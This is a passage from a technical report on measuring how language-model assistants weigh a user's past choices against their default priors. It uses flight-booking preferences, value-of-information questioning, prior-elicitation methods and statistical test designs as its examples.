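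Two methods that had the language model write and update summaries of a user's habits did no better than having no history, with regrets of 374 and 376. By contrast, Singh and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 82.6 to 90.3 percent by having it describe the user before replying. The results probably differ because their invented users had preferences that followed from a description, while the tool users' habits were random. A summary can omit a habit that fits no recognizable type of person, even when a table of counts records it.

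The program has three weaknesses. It makes little use of the wording of a request. When two-thirds of the ordinary requests hinted at the right tool, a language model with a short list of recent successes had a regret of 143, compared with 235 for the program. The program is also vulnerable to mistaken judgments. Reversing 20 percent of the feedback roughly halved its advantage over a model with no history, from 111 requests to 54. Withholding half of the feedback did less harm. The program also starts with no knowledge of what people in general prefer. This works because it sees about 50 requests for each type of task, but an assistant with only three bookings to learn from also needs a population prior.

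### Asking a question worth several bookings

Sometimes the assistant uses the evidence correctly but has too little of it. It can then ask the traveller a question, ideally one that people with the default preference would answer differently from people with a rival preference.

When the expensive flight is also the fastest, each booking of it multiplies the odds of type B by only 1.33. The assistant could instead offer two flights with the same times and stops, one of which costs $100 more and has a roomier seat. If 80 percent of type-B travellers and 10 percent of the others would choose the roomier seat, choosing it multiplies the odds by 8. About seven of the ambiguous bookings would be needed for a similar effect, since together they multiply the odds by about 7.5. Two independent choices of the roomier seat would raise the probability of type B from 5 to 77 percent.

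Whether a question is worth the traveller's time is a separate matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent calculate this before it asks:

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of asking

After two expensive bookings at the original odds, the assistant recommends the cheap flight and has a 56 percent chance of being right. Waiting for one more ordinary booking would raise its chance on the following trip to 61 percent on average, and asking about the seat would raise it to 67 percent. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the traveller would accept the interruption for an 11-point improvement.

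Asking a complete stranger the same question has no value under this formula, because even if the stranger chooses the roomier seat, the probability of type B rises only to 30 percent and the cheap flight remains the better recommendation. The answers to two questions might change the recommendation, but the method calculates only the value of the next question.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But better questions cannot help a model that fails to use the answers, and in the flight study, more revealing choices did not help Gemma.

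An informative answer also misleads more when it is wrong. If one answer in ten is a slip, choosing the roomier seat multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 8. After two expensive bookings, the correct probability of type B would then be 61 percent, but an assistant that ignored slips would estimate 75 percent. People may also choose differently when they are not actually paying.

The more serious problem is that the language model estimates the probabilities in the calculation. Suppose its prior for type B is 0.1 percent when the true share is 5 percent. After two expensive bookings, its estimate rises to 0.7 percent, and a choice of the roomier seat would raise it only to 5 percent. No answer would change the recommendation, so the calculation gives the question no value and the assistant never asks it. A developer could avoid this by taking the starting probabilities from data on real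 travellers, or by having the assistant occasionally ask every traveller a question, regardless of the answer it predicts.

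## How to tell whether a person's judgments were overridden

An assistant whose prior is too narrow is unlikely to detect the error itself, so someone else has to check for it. Suppose a developer asks an assistant how likely a new traveller is to take the cheaper of two flights, and it answers 90 percent. The traveller then takes the more expensive flight six times out of six. The assistant lowers its estimate to 70 percent but still recommends the cheaper flight.

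The averaging formula turns these numbers into a prior weight, m. Six dearer bookings out of six should lower a default of 0.9 to 0.9m/(m + 6), so

0.9m / (m + 6) = 0.70, which gives m = 21

The assistant behaves as though its default had the weight of 21 bookings. Whether that is too much depends on how much real travellers differ from one another. If their differences imply a weight of 4, the right estimate is 0.9 × 4/10 = 0.36, so the assistant should already be recommending the more expensive flight and the override is unwarranted. The recommendation would change after four bookings of more expensive flights with a weight of 4, but only after seventeen with a weight of 21.

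### Estimating the right prior weight

The weight of 4 has to come from records of what people chose, and two bookings per traveller are enough for a rough estimate. If all travellers had the same inclination, knowing someone's first booking would not help to predict the second. The more they differ, the more often a person who took the dearer flight once will take it again. Let b be the share of all bookings that are dearer, and s the share among bookings that follow a dearer one. Then

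m = (1 − s) / (s − b)

If b is 10 percent and s is 28 percent, m is 0.72/0.18 = 4. A weight of 21 would be right only if s were 14 percent.

With longer records, a statistician can compare how widely the travellers' totals vary with how widely they would vary by chance if everyone were alike. If R is the ratio of the two variances and each traveller has made n bookings,

m = (n − R) / (R − 1)

Ten bookings each and a ratio of 2.8 again give a weight of 4.

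Both estimates need many people. Among 1,000 travellers, about 100 start with a more expensive booking, so chance could easily move the 28 percent to anywhere between 19 and 37. The weight could then be anything from about 2 to 9. That range excludes 21, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should recommend, because the cheap flight is still the better choice if the weight is above 7.5. Records from 10,000 travellers would narrow the range to between 3 and 5.

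The choices also have to be comparable across travellers. If some travellers see only small price differences, they will take the more expensive flight more often, regardless of their taste. The calculation counts this as a difference in taste, so the weight comes out too low and the assistant appears less responsive to people's judgments than it is.

The formulas assume that inclinations vary smoothly from person to person. We could avoid this assumption by looking up what travellers with exactly this record did next, but such travellers are scarce. With a weight of 4, about 18 in 10,000 travellers take the more expensive flight all six times. With a weight of 21, only one in 28,000 would, so this traveller is very unusual by the assistant's standards.

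*Had enough of experts?* (2024) measured how useful a language model's prior is in practice, which is separate from how firmly the model holds it. The study counted how many real weather observations a simple statistical method needed to predict better than the model's prior. In many cases it needed only two, the smallest number it could use, because the prior conflicted with the data.

### A test procedure

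The table lists checks that a developer can run with records of people's choices. For each person, the developer should hold back a few choices and score the predictions against them.

| Check | Telling result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Record the default as probabilities, before any judgments | A common preference gets almost no probability | A prior narrower than the population |
| Add judgments one at a time | The prediction stops moving short of the person's record | Weak updating, or a preference the model cannot represent |
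| Shuffle the person's choices among the offers | The prediction is the same as with the real record | Task recognition only |
| Reverse the choices | The model follows reversals towards its default but not away from it | A prior that is too strong |
| Change the order | The prediction changes | Uneven updating |
| Give the same judgments to a simple statistical model | It stays at the default too | Thin evidence |
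| Ask for the model's belief about the person | The belief has moved but the recommendation has not | A belief the model does not act on |

The probabilities matter most in the second check. The three assistants below all start by giving the cheap flight a probability of 90 percent, and all lower it to 70 percent after six bookings of more expensive flights.

| How the assistant works | After 3 | After 6 | After 12 | After 24 |
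|---|---|---|---|---|
| It averages, with a default worth 21 bookings | 79% | 70% | 57% | 42% |
| It thinks in two types, and gives the rarer one a prior of one in 650,000 | 90% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| It keeps its default at full weight but soon forgets older bookings | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The assistant that sorts travellers into types seems to serve this traveller badly after three bookings but serves them well after twelve. The forgetful assistant seems the most responsive at first, but it never changes its recommendation.

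The first row could reflect either a strong prior or weak updating. A default worth 4 bookings would produce exactly the same figures if the model counted each real booking as 0.19 of one. More bookings cannot separate the two explanations here, but the developer can separate them by testing a preference about which the model has no expectations. For example, the developer could mark the flights with arbitrary colours and have a traveller always choose green. If the assistant learns the preference for green within six bookings but not the preference for more expensive flights, its updating works and its prior is at fault.

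Fitting a formula to the whole curve can also separate the two, if the formula suits the model. Arora and colleagues used their formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but the model could learn that behaviour from examples as easily as before.

### Shuffling, swapping and reversing a record

The model's prediction from a shuffled record can estimate its default, but one shuffle is not enough. Chochlakis and colleagues found that defaults obtained this way varied from run to run about as much as ordinary predictions did, even with random sampling switched off. A true prior should hardly change from one random set of labels to another, so a developer should average over several shuffles.

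Another common control replaces the person's record with somebody else's. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show how this can mislead. Their model sorted news articles into categories using a user's earlier articles, and it did worse when given a random user's articles instead. However, a random user also writes about other subjects, and category labels alone, without the articles, reproduced 86 percent of the gap. Compared with a similar user's history, a person's own history improved the model's score by 3.2 percentage points for users it had trained on. For new users the improvement was 0.65 points, which could be chance. In the flight test, the replacement record should therefore come from someone who flies similar routes at similar prices.

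A control can show that a model uses a person's record, but the model may still not use much of it. In *APeB* (2026), a test of personalized agents, shuffling users' histories lowered the accuracy of two models, so the models had been using the histories. But extending the histories from 60 entries to 240 did not improve accuracy.

When a test reverses only some of a person's choices, the rest may still support the original prediction. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how models predict people's preferences between two replies. To avoid this problem, it keeps a partly reversed record only if every user in the dataset who fits that record would prefer the other reply. It then measures how often the model's prediction flips.

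The developer should report separate flip rates for reversals that turn an unusual traveller into an ordinary one and for reversals in the other direction. If a model's prior is too strong, its answers will flip more often in the first case than in the second, and a single combined rate would hide the difference. A correct reasoner would also show some of this asymmetry, and the averaging formula with the population's weight gives the amount to expect.

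### Order and a simple rival

If a traveller has made four expensive bookings and two cheap ones, the assistant's prediction may depend on which came last. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that the expected error from using one arbitrary order is never less than the error of the prediction averaged over all orders, where error is the distance from the correct Bayesian probabilities under the loss introduced earlier. If averaging over a dozen orders brings the assistant close to the right estimate, its prior is probably sound and the problem is how it reads a list. Averaging would discard useful information when the order matters, such as when a traveller's taste has changed.

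The simple statistical baseline should be the averaging formula with the population's default and weight. The raw share of past choices would be a poor baseline because, if a person's only past booking was the more expensive option, it would predict with certainty that they would choose the more expensive option again. Chlon and colleagues found that two Qwen 2.5 models' predictions of coin flips were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw share, most clearly when the models had seen few flips.

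If this rival predicts the held-back choices better than the assistant does, the bookings contained information that the assistant did not use. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the assistant also has information about routes, seasons and airlines. It could predict better by starting from a better default, without using the bookings.

### Grouping people in two ways

Errors will usually be larger for people with atypical preferences and for people with minority preferences, so the developer needs to look at the two groups separately.

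| | Near the model's default | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the population | Few errors, whether or not the model learns | Overrides here are likely to be unwarranted |
| Rare in the population | The model does well without having learned anything | A correct reasoner would also make errors |

The model's prior is responsible if, among people whose tastes are equally common, errors grow as those tastes get further from the model's default. If errors grow only as tastes become rarer, the model may be doing as well as the evidence allows.

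Within each group, the developer can compare how far the prediction has moved from the default toward the person's record, as suggested earlier for annotators. In the worked case, the default is 90 percent cheap and the record is 0 percent, so the gap is 90 points. The assistant has closed 20 of them, or 22 percent, but with a weight of 4 it should have closed 60 percent. The developer should use one set of choices to measure people's distance from the default and another to measure the share of the gap closed.

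### Drawing out a model's prior

Asking a model for its default once is enough to find the preference it rates most likely, but not to find how much probability it gives to a rare one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked open models to spread probabilities over 300 American airports as destinations for travellers of various ages and levels of education. Each question was repeated up to twenty times. The five most likely destinations soon stopped changing, but the least likely ones did not. For flights from Indianapolis, the 70-billion-parameter Llama named 19 destinations in one answer and 32 over twenty answers, while the 8-billion-parameter version named 29 in one answer and 100 over twenty.

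Llama models of different sizes also disagreed, producing the same five favourites in less than 13 percent of cases. Switching models changed the answers more than rewording the question did, so a developer who upgrades a model should record the defaults again. Huang and colleagues measured whether the answers were reproducible and did not compare them with where people fly.

A newer method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, so it does not depend on the model's self-reports. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, collect these probabilities over many prompts that contain no evidence for any answer. They treat each set of probabilities as a common prior plus noise and solve for the prior. For these prompts, the estimate reduces to the average of the log odds, pulled slightly towards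 equal probabilities.

One test of the method used questions that mention two people and don't give enough information to choose between them. The right answer is "unknown", and the usual score measures whether a model leans towards the stereotyped person. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores on questions about disability and religion, but the recovered priors were quite different. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown", and its guesses went both towards and against the stereotype. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown" and leaned towards the stereotype when it did pick a person. A score for how often an assistant recommends cheap flights could hide the same kind of difference.

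The margins of error around these priors were narrow, but the equations used to calculate them make their width depend on the number of prompts and an assumed noise level. Narrow margins show that the average is well measured, though the model's individual answers may still vary.

Cheng and colleagues use "prior" for what this report calls a default prediction. It could reveal the 90 percent for the cheap flight, but not whether that figure carries as much weight as 4 bookings or 21.

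### Chains of guesses

Iterated in-context learning can also reveal the weight. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapted the method from experiments on people. For coins, it works as follows.

1. Show the model the results of ten flips.
2. Ask how many heads it expects in another 100 flips.
3. Treat the answer as the coin's true bias and generate ten new flips from it.
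4. Show the model only the new flips and ask again.

One can question a model in a chain, using each answer to generate the next question. If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior, whatever the first question was. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of twelve rounds with GPT-4. In one version, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then picked the next age at random between one and the predicted lifespan.

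They also checked how well one of the recovered priors, about how strongly causes produce or prevent effects, explained other judgments by GPT-4. They compared it with a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. The recovered prior did slightly better for causes that produce an effect (a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21) and slightly worse for causes that prevent one (0.27 against 0.26).

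A developer could run the same chain with bookings instead of flips. If an average of 10 percent of the bookings in the final answers are the more expensive ones, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the prior weight is about 4. A standard deviation of 6 points would mean a weight of about 21.

In the coin experiment, GPT-4's answers piled up near 0 and 100 percent heads, as though it believed that most coins were completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such belief could produce the same pattern. If the model repeats the share of heads it has seen, answering 70 percent after seven heads in ten, the chain wanders at random until it reaches ten heads or none, then stays there because the model keeps predicting the same result.

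They address this by starting chains from different values. Chains should reach a real prior from any start, whereas the copying model's result depends on the start. It ends at all heads in 70 percent of chains that begin with seven heads. GPT-4o mini behaved like the copying model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same distribution, centred on a fair coin, from every start. All six models they tested passed this check on lifespans. They did not test GPT-4, so its coin prior remains in doubt.

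This check would also miss some errors. Suppose an assistant has a prior worth 4 bookings but always answers with its best estimate instead of a random draw. The starting points of its chains would stop affecting its answers, but the answers would vary too little. With ten bookings per round, the developer would calculate a weight of 9.6 instead of 4. Asking the same question many times would reveal the problem, because a model that draws at random gives varied answers.

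Falck and colleagues describe another method, in which the developer has the model generate many long series of bookings, each for a new traveller. How much the share of more expensive bookings varies between series shows how uncertain the model is about travellers in general. This works only if the model's predictions do not drift within a series, and in long series they often did.

### Stated beliefs and actual recommendations

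Asking a model to state its prior can help distinguish a narrow prior from weak updating. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its probabilities before and after some evidence, then compares the second answer with what Bayes' rule implies given the first. In the earlier example of two types of traveller, each pricier booking multiplies the odds of type B by 2.67. An assistant that starts by giving type B a probability of 0.1 percent and reaches 26 percent after six pricier bookings has updated correctly from a bad prior. An assistant that starts at 5 percent should reach 95 percent, so if it only reaches 26 percent, it has updated too weakly.

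A model's stated prior may differ from the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) recovered the prior behind GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions by fitting a simple formula to them, and it differed from the stated one. Filbry and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities often contradicted one another when requested in separate conversations, though the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. The before and after questions therefore belong in the same conversation.

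The model should be asked for its recommendation separately from its belief, so that stating the belief cannot influence the recommendation. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the two apart when they asked four models for diagnoses and for the probability that a patient had a condition. They then tested whether the models diagnosed the condition more often as the stated probability rose, which they should. They also tested whether the diagnosis helped to predict if the patient really had the condition once the stated probability was known, which it should not.

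The decisions usually shifted in the right direction. But in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, they contained information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. Adding the decision reduced a forecast's error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 percent for the other models, though for those the margin of error sometimes included zero.

The equivalent test for flights compares travellers for whom the assistant states a 30 percent chance of booking the more expensive flight. If those to whom it recommends that flight choose it more often than the rest, the assistant has used information about them that its stated figure leaves out. Yamin and colleagues stress that passing both tests doesn't prove that a model holds the belief it states.

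Capable models' stated beliefs seem to be fairly good guides to their other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models sixteen questions about each case, on subjects ranging from kidney disease to the party game Werewolf. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90 percent as well as all the remaining answers together did. It was much less informative for weak models.

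They also found that a model's stated belief depends on the line of reasoning it happens to produce beforehand. In the two models they examined, this accounted for about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case. A belief from one run and a recommendation from another may therefore disagree by chance, so the developer should average several runs of each.

Even a disagreement that remains after averaging does not by itself identify the cause of the failure. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same caution in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which compared agents' beliefs with their moves in simple grid worlds. Another check is to tell the assistant that the traveller prefers expensive flights. If it still recommends the cheap one, inferring the preference better will not help, as with the untrained Gemma in the flight study. *APeB* tried something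 similar by replacing users' raw histories with a written list of their preferences. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.9 for a Qwen model and did not change for GPT-5.2. With 500 test sessions, all of these results could be due to chance.

### How many people a test needs

Five judgments are too few to tell whether the model overrode one person's preferences. Someone who chooses the more expensive flight five times out of five might choose it anywhere from 48 to 100 percent of the time, using the usual 95 percent margin. One more booking wouldn't be enough either. In the worked case, another booking of the more expensive flight would favor the correct estimate over the assistant's by only about two to one, and a booking of the cheaper flight would favor the assistant's by about the same ratio.

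A group can settle it. Suppose the developer finds travellers who have all taken the dearer flight six times out of six, and looks at each one's seventh booking. The assistant predicts that 70 percent will be cheap, and the population's weight predicts 36 percent. The usual formula for the number of people needed is

N = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the assistant's figure and p₁ the rival one. It allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. The answer here is 15 travellers. Because such records are so rare, finding 15 means searching through about 8,400 people. If the right figure were 60 percent instead of 36, which corresponds to a weight of 12, the test would need about 170 such travellers. With that weight, only about 1.3 people in 10,000 take the dearer flight six times out of six, so the developer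 would have to search through about 1.3 million.

More bookings from the same travellers help less than bookings from new travellers. Ten more bookings from one person in this group give about as much information as one booking each from five or six people. Repeating a prompt for the same person gives no new information about people, although it reduces the noise in the model's answers.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem. Suppose 5 percent of travellers have an unusual taste, and a repair raises the assistant's accuracy for them from 30 to 70 percent while everyone else stays at 90. Overall accuracy rises only from 87 to 89 percent, and detecting that change would take about 4,100 travellers with each version of the assistant. If the developer tested only the unusual travellers, 21 with each version would be enough, and screening about 420 people would find 21.

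### False alarms

Checking people one at a time produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 travellers have had an unwarranted override, and a developer checks all 1,000 with a test that catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would flag 16 real cases and 49 false ones. Testing the flagged travellers again on new bookings would leave about 13 real cases and 2 false ones.

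When a person answers inconsistently, a model can look as if it overrode their judgments, because even a good reasoner would have little reason to move away from the default. The simplest check is to offer the same choice twice. With two options, someone who follows their own taste 80 percent of the time will give the same answer twice only 68 percent of the time, so even a moderate rate of disagreement between repeated answers is a warning sign. A developer can also add noise on purpose, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did by replacing some of the simulated travellers' choices with random ones. One random choice made no clear difference to how often the trained flight models agreed with the Bayesian assistant, but three reduced the agreement.

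The prediction may also match the default because the default is right about this person. A traveller may have booked six expensive flights on an employer's account and now want a cheap one for a holiday. Recommending the cheap flight would then be correct even though it contradicts the earlier bookings, so the developer should score the recommendation against held-back choices rather than the bookings in the prompt. Even if the right estimate for the cheap flight is 36 percent, more than a third of travellers with six more expensive bookings will choose it next.
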